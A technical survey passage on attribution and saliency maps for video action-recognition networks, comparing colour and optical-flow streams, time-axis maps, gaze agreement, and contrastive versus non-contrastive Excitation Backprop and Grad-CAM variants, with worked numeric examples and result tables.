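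Tran and Cheong also used the flow stream to produce learned attention, which scales the appearance stream's features so that they concentrate on the moving person. They show this attention at five depths of the network for two clips, a handstand walk and a cartwheel, below the frames and flow images. Accuracy on UCF101 was highest, at 87.2 per cent, when the attention came from the first pooling layer alone, and fell to 85.0 per cent when it came from all five pooling layers. They explain that activations in higher layers are more abstract and need not correspond to foreground objects. If so, a flow-stream map from a deep layer does not reliably outline whatever moved, even after camera motion has been removed.

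Removing camera movement can discard useful evidence. In video from a head-mounted camera, the wearer's head movements are a clue to the action. Ma, Fan and Kitani (2016), in *Going Deeper into First-Person Activity Recognition*, therefore left them in the flow and let the network learn which movements were useful. They report that some units learned to respond to hand movement separately from the movement of the whole scene. In such a network, a map that spreads across the background could be accurate, because a turn of the head produces flow across the whole frame.

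### One map or two after fusion

When the streams merge before the end of the network, they share a single score, but a gradient method can still produce a map for each stream by using the gradients at the last convolutional layer of each branch before the merge. *Data-Efficient and Interpretable Classification of Circulating Tumor Cell Phenotypes in Microfluidic Devices* (2026) does this with a network that classifies the paths of cells rather than videos, with one branch for position and another for velocity. The paper applies Grad-CAM to each branch to find which time steps mattered. Because both maps come from the same score, their magnitudes are easier to compare than those of maps from two separate networks, unless each map is rescaled separately.

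The two maps depend on how the network combines the streams. Suppose that at one location the appearance feature is 4 and the flow feature is 1. If the network adds them, the score is 5, and gradient times activation gives 4 in the appearance map and 1 in the flow map. If the network multiplies them, the score is 4. The gradient is then 1 for the appearance feature and 4 for the flow feature, so each map contains the whole score of 4, and adding the maps would count it twice. Any division of the score between the streams would be arbitrary in this case, because setting either feature to zero removes the entire score.

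After fusion, the network has only one set of features, so a map computed from them reflects both streams together. It may peak on a hand because of how the hand looks, how it moves, or both.

### Maps with a time axis

Networks with 3D filters, such as I3D, keep time as a dimension instead of merging it in the first layer. Their last convolutional layer has activations Aⱼ(t, x, y), where j is the channel and t the time step, so the map can have a time axis as well. *Saliency Tubes* (2019) extends class activation mapping in this way:

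M(t, x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼ Aⱼ(t, x, y), for the channels with wⱼ ≥ τ

Here wⱼ is the weight from channel j to the class, and τ is a threshold that drops channels with little influence. A positive threshold also drops every channel that lowers the class score. Interpolation then enlarges the result to the length and frame size of the original clip. The method needs no retraining.

The paper applies it to a 3D network that takes 16 frames as input and was trained on Kinetics, then adapted to UCF101 or EPIC-Kitchens. EPIC-Kitchens is a set of kitchen videos filmed from the wearer's viewpoint. In a tai chi clip from UCF101, the values were high during a backward step and a movement of the left hand, but not during the forward step between them. In a kitchen clip of someone opening a door, the values were high on the hand at first, then on the moving door, and stayed high where the door had been after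 it left the picture.

That lingering patch may reflect the limited time resolution of such maps. A network that shrinks the time axis has few time steps left at its last layer, and interpolation spreads them over the clip. Timing is also blurred in networks that keep the time axis at full length. The 3D network in *PERF-Net* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2020) keeps all 64 time steps up to its last layer, where the spatial grid is 7 × 7, but each value in that layer is computed from more than 20 frames, or almost a second of video.

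*Saliency Tubes* also compares the 3D network with a temporal segment network, which processes frames one at a time, on a clip where someone stirs, mainly in the middle. The frame-by-frame network had highlighted regions throughout the clip, while the 3D network had them only in some frames, where there was movement. The paper concludes that the frame-by-frame network relies on appearance and the 3D network on motion. One clip is weak evidence for this, and the two networks also differ in architecture and pretraining. A network that scores every frame separately also tends to have a highlighted region in every frame, whatever it has learned. *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models* (2020) reached nearly the opposite conclusion after scoring maps of 3D networks against optical flow. Its Grad-CAM maps mainly highlighted context, and it argues that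 3D networks do not learn motion effectively without additional steps.

The same formula would work on a 3D flow stream, where a map could show whether the evidence came near the start or the end of the clip. The stacked design loses this timing because its first-layer filters cover all the flow fields at once, while those in a 3D stream cover only a few neighbouring ones. The map still wouldn't show the direction of motion, because each filter adds the horizontal and vertical channels together.

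### Published maps of the two streams

The evidence on how the two streams' maps differ in action recognition is a handful of chosen pictures. The clearest set comes from Li and colleagues, who trained three copies of their 3D network on Kinetics-600, an enlarged version of Kinetics with 600 classes and about 500,000 clips. One copy takes colour frames, one takes optical flow, and one, which they call the pose stream, takes colour frames with each person's limbs drawn on as coloured lines. Alone, the three reached 80.4, 69.5 and 79.3 per cent accuracy. Summing the scores of the colour and flow streams gave 81.4 per cent, and summing all three gave 82.0.

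Li and colleagues show normalised Grad-CAM maps from the last block of each stream for nine clips. In three of the clips (arm wrestling, a sit-up and a baby climbing a ladder), only the pose stream identified the action correctly. The sit-up involves a barbell, and the colour and flow maps both concentrate on it, which fits the wrong answer "bench press", while the pose map covers the whole body. For the arm wrestling, Li and colleagues suggest that there was too little movement for the flow stream and that the background interfered with the colour stream.

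All three streams correctly classified three more clips, which show polo, a pillow fight and a sword fight, and their maps for these clips mostly highlight similar places. In the polo clip, the colour and flow maps are both strongest on the player on the right, who moves the most. The last three clips show unboxing, basket weaving and napkin folding, and have no detected pose.

The colour and flow maps are notably alike in the sit-up and polo clips. This is not very surprising, because a moving object such as a barbell is also visible in the colour frames, and the colour stream here takes 64 frames and can pick up movement by itself. The choice of clips limits any wider conclusion. Li and colleagues picked them to explain what pose adds, and the six clips sorted by outcome include none that the flow stream got right and the colour stream got wrong. If each map shows its own stream's prediction,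 the maps also differ in class as well as in input whenever the streams predict different classes.

Du, Yuan and colleagues (2018), in *Interaction-aware Spatio-temporal Pyramid Attention Networks for Action Classification*, show attention maps from both streams for two UCF101 actions, applying eye make-up and ice dancing, with five frames of each. A learned attention layer inside each stream gives every location in every sampled frame a weight, using features from up to three depths of the network, and the maps mark the locations whose weight exceeds 0.5. The weights don't depend on which class a researcher asks about, so they can't show the evidence for "ice dancing" as opposed to another class.

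Du and colleagues use the pictures mainly to compare one, two and three depths, and say that the regions are more specific and accurate with three. The accuracy figures are firmer evidence that the layer helps. On the first split of UCF101, adding the layer with three depths raised accuracy from 85.2 to 88.2 per cent for the colour stream, from 83.1 to 86.5 for the flow stream, and from 92.6 to 95.1 for the two streams averaged together. Du and colleagues do not discuss how the regions differ between colour and flow, and a second set of pictures, with four other actions, covers only the colour stream.

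*Dynamics are Important for the Recognition of Equine Pain in Video* (Broomé, Gleerup and colleagues, 2019) also presents heat maps from a two-stream network, in this case one that recognises pain in horses. The study used almost ten hours of video of six horses, some of it recorded while the horses were in moderate, reversible pain. The camera was fixed, so the flow contains no camera movement. The best network has two recurrent streams, which carry information from one time step to the next and keep the ten time steps of each sequence separate. It adds the flow features to the colour features at each location, to emphasise the parts of the picture that moved. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 73.5, compared with 71.3 for colour alone and 69.8 for flow alone. Four veterinary experts averaged 54.6 on a sample of the clips.

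The maps cover only the colour stream, for two sequences. Broomé and colleagues also simplified Grad-CAM by displaying only the channel with the largest absolute gradient, rather than the weighted sum of all channels. This omits what the other channels contributed, and if the chosen channel's gradient is negative, the map marks evidence against the prediction. In both sequences, the highlighted region followed the horse smoothly and at times settled on the eye, muzzle or shoulder. For another network, which extracts features from each frame before combining them over time, the region often jumped to the background.

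Broomé and colleagues describe this part of the study as inconclusive, but their results for individual horses are good evidence that the rival network depended on the background. That network had sometimes treated hay in a corner or a barred background as a sign of pain. It scored above 90 on two of the horses but only 32.1 on horse 5, which stood in front of plain screens. The two-stream network scored 76.5 on that horse. These scores are little help in understanding the flow stream, for which there is no map.

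### Counts over many videos

*Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences* (Solopova, Schmidt and Kolossa, 2025) compares two networks that detect deepfakes, videos in which software has altered a face. One network takes single frames and the other takes optical flow, and they are about equally accurate, at 81.5 and 80.0 per cent. To make a map, the method adds noise to the features of one layer and searches for the most noise that each location can take before the prediction suffers. The locations that tolerate the least noise are the most important. Solopova and colleagues chose the layers by eye, preferring those with the clearest maps.

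They then measured the maps over a held-out 15 per cent of their videos. Their "temporal consistency" measure was twice as high for the flow network as for the frame network (0.86 against 0.43 on fakes). By its formula, this number is the average share of the picture that the map highlights, so it mainly shows that the flow network's maps cover most of the face crop. They also measured the overlap between the highlighted regions in consecutive frames (the shared area divided by the combined area), which was 0.76 for the flow network and 0.82 for the frame network. But larger regions overlap more by chance. Two random regions that each cover 86 per cent of a picture would overlap by about 0.76, and two that each cover 43 per cent by about 0.27, so only the frame network's maps are clearly steadier than chance.

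Eight people also marked the most suspicious parts of the face in 27 of the fakes. The frame network's maps highlighted the part that most of them chose in 17 videos, and the flow network's maps did so in 11. The frame network's maps matched people's choices better around the mouth, while the flow network's maps matched them well around the eyes and forehead and at the visible edges of the fake. But on an F1 score over the three most popular parts, the flow network scored higher, 52.7 to 45.4. The two measures rank the networks differently, and 27 videos are too few to settle which one matches people better. The networks also have different architectures, so not every difference between their maps comes from the input.

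### Comparison with human gaze

Lai, Khan and colleagues made a larger comparison, using eye tracking, in *Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They tested two-stream networks with 3D filters on Hollywood-2 (1,707 film clips in 12 action classes) and UCF Sports (150 clips in nine classes). Other researchers had already recorded where 19 people looked in these clips, 12 of whom were trying to recognise the action.

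People tend to look at the middle of a screen, so a map that always peaked there would match their gaze fairly well. Lai and colleagues chose two measures that correct for this. Shuffled AUC is the probability that a map has a higher value at a point where people looked in this clip than at a point where they looked in other clips. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Information gain measures, in bits, how much better the map predicts where people look than a general preference for the centre does.

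They compared five sources of attention. The simplest needs no training and sums the squared activations of all channels at each location. Like an attention map, it is computed afterwards, but it is not tied to any class. Two others are learned, one with a softmax, which makes the weights over the whole picture sum to one, and the other with a sigmoid, which sets each weight separately between 0 and 1. The fourth is learned with recorded gaze as the target, and the fifth replaces the network's attention with the recorded gaze. In the "early" design, the attention comes from the first block of the flow stream and scales the features of the colour stream. In the "late" design, it comes from the fused features near the end of the network. The results for UCF Sports were as follows.

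| Source of attention | Shuffled AUC, early | Accuracy, early | Shuffled AUC, late | Accuracy, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared activations | 0.687 | 80.9 | 0.730 | 68.1 |
| Learned, softmax | 0.753 | 61.7 | 0.708 | 74.5 |
| Learned, sigmoid | 0.685 | 83.0 | 0.726 | 78.7 |
| Learned, with gaze as target | 0.754 | 83.0 | 0.716 | 61.7 |
| Recorded gaze | 0.909 | 91.5 | 0.864 | 91.5 |

All the network's own maps agree with human gaze better than chance, but much less well than recorded gaze does. The same was true on Hollywood-2, where the squared activations scored 0.640 in the early design and 0.713 in the late one, compared with 0.918 and 0.884 for recorded gaze. Their information gain was 0.25 and 0.50 bits, compared with 2.2 and 1.5 bits for recorded gaze.

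The early column covers maps from the flow stream and the late column covers maps from both streams together, but the two designs also take their maps from opposite ends of the network. The late maps' closer match to human gaze could therefore be due to depth just as well as to colour. Lai and colleagues give no score for a map from the colour stream alone.

Closer agreement with human gaze did not reliably go with better recognition. On UCF Sports, the early softmax attention was among the closest to human gaze but had the lowest accuracy in its column. On Hollywood-2, the late softmax attention agreed with gaze least of the five but had the best mean average precision, 71.7 compared with 71.1 for recorded gaze. UCF Sports has only 47 test clips, so one clip changes accuracy by about two percentage points. That is the whole gap between the squared activations and the sigmoid attention in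 the early design, but the early softmax attention is nine clips behind the next lowest entry in its column. Agreement with gaze also did not indicate whether the network had classified a clip correctly. For the squared activations in the late design on Hollywood-2, the shuffled AUC was 0.716 for correctly classified clips and 0.713 for misclassified ones.

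## Contrastive maps: evidence for one class against the rest

A non-contrastive Excitation Backprop map marks whatever supports a class, even if it supports many other classes just as well. A contrastive map is meant to remove that shared evidence. It is the map for the class minus a map for "not this class", with negative values set to zero.

### The dual unit

Zhang and colleagues introduced the contrastive map together with Excitation Backprop. They add an imaginary "dual" output unit, connected to the same hidden units as the real one but with the sign of every weight reversed. If the real unit detects elephants, the dual unit detects "non-elephants". Excitation Backprop follows only positive weights, so starting from the dual unit, it follows the connections it skips when starting from the real one.

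In the dunk example, the class has weights of 0.6, 0.4 and −1 to the hidden units h1, h2 and h3, so the dual unit has weights of −0.6, −0.4 and 1. Only the weight to h3 is positive, so h3 gets all the probability and passes 0.9 of it to the player's body and 0.1 to the hoop.

| | Body | Hoop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map for "dunk" | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Map for "not a dunk" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 |
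| Difference | −0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Contrastive map | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The peak moves from the player to the hoop because the player's body, which holds more than half of the evidence for a dunk, holds an even larger share of the evidence against one.

The two maps each sum to one, so their difference sums to zero. Unless the maps are identical, the difference is positive somewhere, so the contrastive map highlights something even for a class to which the network assigns almost no probability. The difference does not sum to zero if no active hidden unit has a negative weight to the class, because the dual unit's map is then empty and the contrastive map is the same as the non-contrastive one.

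### Why one backward pass is enough

Computing two maps would normally take two backward passes, but Excitation Backprop is linear in the signal at the top of the network. Let the row vector P₀ hold the starting probability of each output unit, and let the matrix P₁ hold the chances of stepping from each output unit to each unit in the layer below. The matrices P₂, P₃ and so on do the same for the lower layers. The non-contrastive map C and the dual map C̄ at the chosen layer are then

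C = P₀ P₁ P₂ … Pₙ₋₁

C̄ = P₀ P̄₁ P₂ … Pₙ₋₁

Only the matrix for the top layer differs. Further down, the chances depend on activations and weights that are the same whichever class the pass started from. The shared matrices therefore factor out of the subtraction:

C − C̄ = P₀ (P₁ − P̄₁) P₂ … Pₙ₋₁

Software can subtract after the first step and send the difference down through the remaining layers in a single pass. For the dunk, the difference after the first step is 0.6 at h1, 0.4 at h2 and −1 at h3. The body then gets 0.54 + 0.04 − 0.90 = −0.32 and the hoop gets 0.06 + 0.36 − 0.10 = 0.32, as before.

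The subtraction makes sense only if both sides have the same total, which the normaliser in the stepping rule ensures. Suppose the weight to h3 were −5 instead of −1. With the normaliser, the map would stay the same, because h3 would still be the dual unit's only positive connection and would still get a probability of 1. Without the normaliser in the top layer, h3 would carry a signal of 5. The difference would be −3.92 at the body and −0.08 at the hoop, and the final map would be blank.

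Zhang and colleagues measured the effect with the pointing game on PASCAL VOC07, a set of labelled photographs. They tested GoogleNet on a difficult subset, in which the target object covers less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other kind of object appears. The full method scored 72.3 per cent. Without the normaliser it scored 41.6, slightly worse than always pointing at the centre of the image (42.6). Computing the two unnormalised maps separately and rescaling each to the same total before subtracting raised the score to 58.1, still below the non-contrastive map's 60.4.

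However, normalising removes information about the strength of the opposing evidence, so the map shows only how that evidence is distributed. In the dunk network, a weight of −0.01 to h3 would move the peak to the hoop just as a weight of −5 does.

### Contrast in other methods

Subtracting a dual map does not improve every method. The gradient of the dual unit's score is the negative of the original gradient. A map of gradient magnitudes discards the sign, so the two maps are identical and their difference is zero everywhere. In class activation mapping, the dual of a map M is −M, so the subtraction gives M − (−M) = 2M, which doubles every value without moving the highest point. On the difficult VOC07 images, class activation mapping scored 61.9 per cent with or without contrast.

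Contrast helps deconvolution, an older method related to the gradient map, much more, raising its score on the difficult images from 49.4 to 67.7 per cent. At each ReLU, deconvolution sets negative values in the backward signal to zero. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, show that this step makes the maps easier for people to read but less sensitive to the chosen class. It also makes the backward pass nonlinear, so the contrastive map needs two backward passes, and the resulting maps have to be rescaled before the subtraction.

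Excitation Backprop and deconvolution both discard negative signals during the backward pass, and the dual map restores some of them. Class activation mapping keeps the negative weights throughout, so a dual map adds nothing. The same is true of Grad-CAM, which clips negative values only at the end. If M is the map before clipping, subtracting the clipped map of −M from the clipped map of M gives M.

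### Pointing at an object and drawing a box around it

Zhang and colleagues ran their main tests in 2016 on photographs, using image classifiers that are now old. In the pointing game, they told each method which object to look for and allowed a margin of 15 pixels around it. COCO is a large set of photographs with 80 kinds of object, often several in one picture. The scores for GoogleNet, in per cent, were as follows.

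| Test images | Always the centre | Non-contrastive map | Contrastive map |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC07, all | 69.5 | 79.3 | 85.1 |
| VOC07, difficult | 42.6 | 60.4 | 72.3 |
| COCO, all | 27.7 | 43.6 | 53.8 |
| COCO, difficult | 19.4 | 37.1 | 48.3 |

The contrastive map also beat the non-contrastive one on the other two networks in the study. On COCO, it beat every other method tested for 69 of the 80 object categories, and it did especially well on small objects such as ties and baseball bats.

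Some misses in the pointing game may be due more to the network than to the map. The contrastive map for "sink" pointed at the faucet, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the two usually appearing together. If the classifier uses faucets to recognise sinks, the map is correct, even though the pointing game counts it as an error. Contrast cannot remove such evidence, because faucets may distinguish pictures with sinks from other pictures very well.

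The ranking reversed when the task was to draw a box around the main object in an ImageNet photograph. The box enclosed every location above a threshold, and it counted as an error if its overlap with the correct box was less than half the total area the two covered. The contrastive map had an error rate of 57.0 per cent, compared with 38.7 per cent for the non-contrastive one. Zhang and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each method. The best threshold for the contrastive map was zero, the lowest they tried, so its boxes already enclosed every positive location.

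Both results follow from the definition. The pointing game depends on a single point and is hardest when a picture contains several objects. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the non-contrastive map for "elephant" also highlights a nearby zebra. The zebra is also part of the evidence for "non-elephant", so the subtraction removes it. A box has to cover the whole object, but subtraction also removes the parts of an elephant that resemble other animals, so a box around the most distinctive part, which remains, is too small. In the dunk example, the contrastive map would help someone find the hoop but would be useless for outlining the player.

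The same trade-off appeared within a single dataset when Zhang and colleagues used the maps to match phrases in captions to regions of photographs. Across all phrases, the top-ranked region was correct slightly more often with the non-contrastive map (28.5 per cent, against 26.2). For regions smaller than a quarter of the image, the contrastive map was clearly better (21.2 per cent, against 15.0). With five guesses allowed, the non-contrastive map found more people (68.6 per cent, against 63.5), while the contrastive map found more clothing (47.6 against 37.7) and more body parts (24.5 against 16.1). An action in a video can involve both a whole person and a small object, so neither map was the obvious choice when researchers extended them to recurrent video networks as EB-R and cEB-R.

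### Contrast against all other classes

To represent "not this class", the dual unit uses only the class's own weights, with their signs reversed. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, tested these negated weights and an alternative, in which they spread the target class's score evenly over all the other output units and start the second backward pass from there. They use layer-wise relevance propagation and carry it down to the pixels.

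Without contrast, Gu and colleagues' maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" each marked both animals in the same photograph, but adding either kind of contrast made each map mark only the right one. To check whether the marked places mattered, they covered a 9 × 9 pixel patch around each map's highest point and measured how far the activation of the correct class fell.

| Method | AlexNet | VGG16 |
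|---|---|---|
| Random patch | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Without contrast | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrast with all other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrast with negated weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

Contrast made a clear difference on AlexNet but very little on VGG16, and the two ways of building contrastive maps performed about equally well. Guided backpropagation produced the largest drop in the correct class's activation on VGG16, but Nie and colleagues found it to be one of the methods less sensitive to the class. A large drop is not evidence that a map is specific to its class, because covering a patch that matters to every class can also lower the correct class's activation a great deal.

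Gu and colleagues attribute the near-identical maps to the ReLU and pooling layers, which let through the same units whichever class the backward pass starts from. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, dispute this and argue that contrast makes the maps more sensitive to the class but does not fix the fault in the backward rule.

### Contrast against a named rival

Contrasting a class with all the others does little to distinguish it from a similar class. The non-contrastive map for "layup" was 0.50 at both the body and the hoop. If that class also has a weight of −1 to h3, subtracting the dual map leaves −0.40 at the body and 0.40 at the hoop, so the layup's contrastive map peaks at the hoop, as the dunk's does. Subtracting the layup's non-contrastive map from the dunk's instead gives 0.08 at the body and −0.08 at the hoop. So although the hoop is the best evidence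 that the clip shows a dunk, the body favors a dunk over a layup.

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) frames contrastive explanation as the question "Why P, rather than Q?" and uses Grad-CAM to answer it. As AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2023) explain in a tutorial, the backward pass starts from the loss between the predicted class P and a chosen class Q, instead of from the score for P. With only two classes, Q must be the other class. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) subtracts the wrong class's activation map from the right class's before any rescaling, because the difference between the two raw scores determines the label.

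Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, make the strength of the contrast adjustable. They compute Grad-CAM for the quantity

S_c − γ S_d

where S_c is the score of the target class, S_d is the score of a similar class and γ sets how much of the rival to subtract. With γ = 0, the result is ordinary Grad-CAM. As γ grows, the map shrinks from the whole object to the details that separate the two classes. Their example is the blue grosbeak, a bird with the same blue body as another species, the grandala, but different wings. Ordinary Grad-CAM concentrates on the body for both species, while the contrastive version picks out the wings.

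Subtracting two finished Grad-CAM maps does not give the same result, because clipping has already set their negative values to 0. If the unclipped value at a location is −1 for the target class and −4 for the rival class, the difference is 3 in the target's favour. In the finished maps both values are 0, so the difference is also 0. Zhang, Gu and colleagues found that subtracting finished maps gave noisy maps.

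They covered the 5 per cent of pixels with the highest map values and measured how much more the target's probability fell than the rival's. On a set of 525 bird species, this relative drop was 0.174 for Grad-CAM. Contrasting the target with the second-ranked class raised it to 0.198, but the third-ranked class gave only 0.178 and the fourth 0.174, so the choice of rival matters a good deal. The measure also favours the contrastive method, because a map scores well by separating exactly those two classes. On a standard test that tracks only the target's probability as pixels are progressively removed, the difference was negligible.

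*CASE* automatically selects as rivals the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target on held-out images. It then removes the part of the target's gradient that points in the same direction as the rivals' average gradient. This removes more than subtraction would. Suppose the target's gradient is 3 on one feature and 1 on another, and the rivals' average gradient is 1 and 0. Subtraction leaves 2 and 1, while *CASE* leaves 0 and 1, dropping the first feature even though it supports the target three times as strongly as it supports the rivals.

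The paper compares the top 5 per cent of pixels in the maps for a network's two most likely classes. The typical overlap was significantly below one half on all four image networks tested with *CASE*, but on only one with Grad-CAM. However, covering the top pixels from *CASE* did not always affect the prediction more than covering those from other methods. On VGG-19, it lowered the probability of the correct class by 0.132 on average, compared with 0.154 for LayerCAM, which uses no contrast. The evidence that distinguishes a class from its rivals is not necessarily the evidence that contributes most to its score.

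### Contrast after the softmax

Another way to bring in the rivals is to explain the probability of a class instead of its score. The probability also depends on the scores of the other classes, which is a drawback for an ordinary gradient map but useful for a contrastive one. In *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), Wang and Wang show what the softmax adds. If class t has score yₜ and probability pₜ, then

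∇pₜ = pₜ(1 − pₜ) × (∇yₜ − Σₛ αₛ∇yₛ), with αₛ = pₛ / (1 − pₜ)

where ∇ stands for the gradient and the sum runs over all the other classes s. The factor in front of the bracket only scales the map as a whole. Inside the bracket is the gradient for the class minus a weighted average of the gradients for its rivals, and each rival's weight is its share of the remaining probability. If the network gives "dunk" a probability of 0.70, "layup" 0.27 and "free throw" 0.03, the layup has a weight of 0.9 and the free throw 0.1. One backward pass from the probability produces all of this automatically.

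*DiffGradCAM* (2025) derives the same weights from the scores. It subtracts a smooth maximum of the rival scores, log Σₛ exp(yₛ), from the target's score, and the gradient of this smooth maximum is Σₛ αₛ∇yₛ.

Simpler choices of weights lose information. Wang and Wang subtracted the plain average of all the other classes on photographs of 200 bird species. The maps looked almost the same as ordinary Grad-CAM, because the other classes partly cancelled out and each had a weight of only 1/199. Subtracting only the highest-scoring other class made the maps for the two most likely classes exact opposites and left the third most likely class out of both.

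Wang and Wang tested the maps by blurring everything in a photograph except the regions that a map marked as positive, then running the network again. They used images in which the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. On the bird photographs, this second class initially had 29.0 per cent of the top two classes' combined probability. Its share rose to 40.6 per cent when they kept the regions from its ordinary Grad-CAM map, and to 77.6 per cent with those from its contrastive map. This is stronger evidence than a pointing-game score because it shows that the marked regions can change the network's decision.

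Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) reproduced the result with their own code in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. They measured a rise from 28.8 per cent to 46.1 per cent with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 75.9 per cent with contrast. Their heat maps had much larger negative areas than the published ones, and they suspect the maps were drawn differently. The method also worked on vision transformers.

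Wang and Wang's argument for contrast exposes a weakness of the dual unit. Adding the same amount to every class's weight on a feature raises all the scores equally and changes no probability, so it should not change the explanation either. An explanation computed after the softmax stays the same because the added amount cancels. Suppose every class in the dunk network gains 5 on its weight to h3, which changes the dunk's weight from −1 to 4. The dual unit no longer has any positive weights, so its map is empty. The contrastive map gives the body 0.84 and the hoop 0.16, so its peak returns to the player, although every prediction is the same as before. Training might not produce such a network, but the example shows that "not this class" in a dual-unit map depends on the signs of one class's weights, which only indirectly indicate how that class compares with the others.

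Wang and Wang found that maps of the score locate objects better, while maps of the probability better show what separates the classes. Zhang and colleagues found much the same trade-off when they drew boxes.

### Contrastive training

Contrastive training, which is common in work on video, is a different technique from contrastive maps. It teaches a network without labels, by making its features similar for two views of the same clip and dissimilar for different clips. This training changes the network's weights by comparing clips, whereas a contrastive map compares classes within one clip and leaves the weights unchanged, so either can be used without the other. In *Self-supervised Video Representation Learning with Cross-Stream Prototypical Contrasting*, Toering, Gatopoulos and colleagues (2021) use a clip's colour frames and its optical flow as two views, an idea they credit to Tian and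 colleagues. They compare clips with learned prototypes, each representing a group of similar clips, rather than with every other clip. *Motion-Focused Contrastive Learning of Video Representations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses maps during contrastive training, adding a penalty when a network's gradient map fails to match the places where the flow changes sharply from one pixel to the next. That gradient comes from the similarity between two views of a clip, so the map is not evidence for any class. The flow guides the training but is not itself one of the views.

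## Contrastive and non-contrastive maps compared on video

On video, non-contrastive maps are much better at locating the person who performs an action, and contrastive maps are better at finding when the action happens. Bargal, Zunino and colleagues (2018) reported both results in *Excitation Backprop for RNNs*, where they computed the two kinds of map for the same network. That network takes colour frames and no optical flow, so the results apply directly only to an appearance stream.

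### Carrying Excitation Backprop through time

In this network, VGG16 extracts features from each frame separately and passes them to an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent layer that updates its memory at every frame. As *Saliency Tubes* points out, the convolutional layers only extract features from single frames, so any use of motion has to come from the LSTM. The LSTM seems to have added little. VGG16 alone, trained on UCF101 frames and on photographs of actions from the web, reached 83.5 per cent accuracy on UCF101, compared with 83.3 per cent with the LSTM.

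An LSTM controls its memory with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory stays and how much new input enters. Andrea Zunino told RSIP Vision's *CVPR Daily* that these gates made the LSTM the hardest part of the extension. A standard LSTM also uses tanh, whose values range from −1 to 1, but EB needs non-negative activations. Bargal and colleagues therefore replaced tanh with a ReLU, which they say performed about as well. The maps explain this modified LSTM, and a standard one might have learned something different.

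With a ReLU, the memory is a sum of non-negative parts, so EB's proportional rule can divide it. Suppose the memory holds 4, the gate keeps half of that, and the current frame adds 3. The new value is 2 + 3 = 5, so the rule would send 0.4 of the probability back to the previous time step and 0.6 to the current frame. The backward pass starts from the chosen class at the last frame and works back to the first, assigning each frame a share of the probability.

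The shares that reach the frames need not add up to one at this point. Bargal and colleagues therefore divide each by the total over all frames and features. If P(i, t) is the probability that reaches feature i of frame t, the normalised value is

N(i, t) = P(i, t) / Σ P, with the sum over every feature of every frame

This is the basis of the non-contrastive map, EB-R. For the contrastive map, cEB-R, a second pass through the LSTM starts from the dual unit for "not this class", and the same normalisation gives N̄(i, t). The method then subtracts:

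D(i, t) = N(i, t) − N̄(i, t)

The difference passes down through VGG16 to its last group of convolutional layers, producing one heat map per frame. Here too, subtracting early avoids a second pass through the image layers. Unlike the contrastive maps for photographs, these maps keep their negative values, which the timing tests rely on.

An earlier version of the study by Bargal and colleagues gives a formula that normalises each feature over time only. Taken literally, it would give a feature totalling 0.004 the same weight as one totalling 0.4. Both versions report identical timing results on spliced videos, so the later version probably corrected the formula without changing the computation.

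### Pointing at the person

For the pointing game, Bargal and colleagues used 3,207 UCF101 videos in 24 classes, for which the THUMOS'14 benchmark supplies a box around the person in each frame. A map scored a hit if a circle 15 pixels across, centred on its highest point, touched the box. They also computed maps with VGG16 alone, treating each frame as a separate photograph, and maps from plain backpropagation, which uses gradients. The scores, in per cent, were as follows.

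| Method | VGG16 alone | VGG16 and LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Non-contrastive EB | 55.8 | 61.5 |
| Contrastive EB | 37.0 | 39.1 |
| Plain backpropagation | 37.3 | 39.2 |

The non-contrastive map, EB-R, beat the contrastive cEB-R by 22 points, and the contrastive maps did no better than plain backpropagation. The earlier version of the study used 1,815 videos in 14 classes and found a gap of 32 points (67.1 against 35.0). The size of the lead depends on which actions the test includes.

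Adding the LSTM raised all three scores, and non-contrastive EB gained the most, at 5.7 points. The backward pass through time may not explain all of these gains, because Bargal and colleagues trained VGG16 further when they added the LSTM, so the two columns come from different networks. The paper also gives no score for always pointing at the centre of the frame, which does well on many photographs, so readers can't tell whether 39 per cent is better than an uninformed guess.

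The result is the opposite of the one for photographs, where the contrastive map scored higher in the pointing game. The results differ because the video boxes surround people, even for a class such as "surfing". All 24 classes include a person, so the person is shared evidence, which contrast is meant to remove. In the photographs, the box for "elephant" surrounds an elephant, which is what separates that class from the others.

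Bargal and colleagues illustrate this with one frame of surfing and one of a basketball dunk. EB-R highlights the surfer and the player, which matches the boxes. cEB-R highlights the waves and the hoop, so both count as misses in the pointing game. In the dunk frame, the peak moves from the player to the hoop, as it did in the small example dunk network above.

Bargal and colleagues call these regions unique to the action and say that highlighting the person gives the classifier no useful information. The pictures don't establish either claim. UCF101 also has a class for shooting a basketball, where a hoop is usually in view, so the hoop helps distinguish a dunk from surfing but does little to distinguish it from a basketball shot. The player's leap might distinguish those two basketball classes better.

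The score is best read as a measure of how well a map finds people. A map can score a hit by marking a person who would have been marked for any class, even though marking the object that led to the prediction can count as a miss. About 61 per cent of cEB-R's peaks fell outside the box. Some were on informative objects such as the hoop and others may have been on irrelevant background, but all count as misses. Plain backpropagation has almost the same score, but its misses may have a different cause, because gradient maps are noisy. Boxes around the hoops and waves would help to separate these cases, but only a test that changes the input could show whether the prediction depends on those objects.

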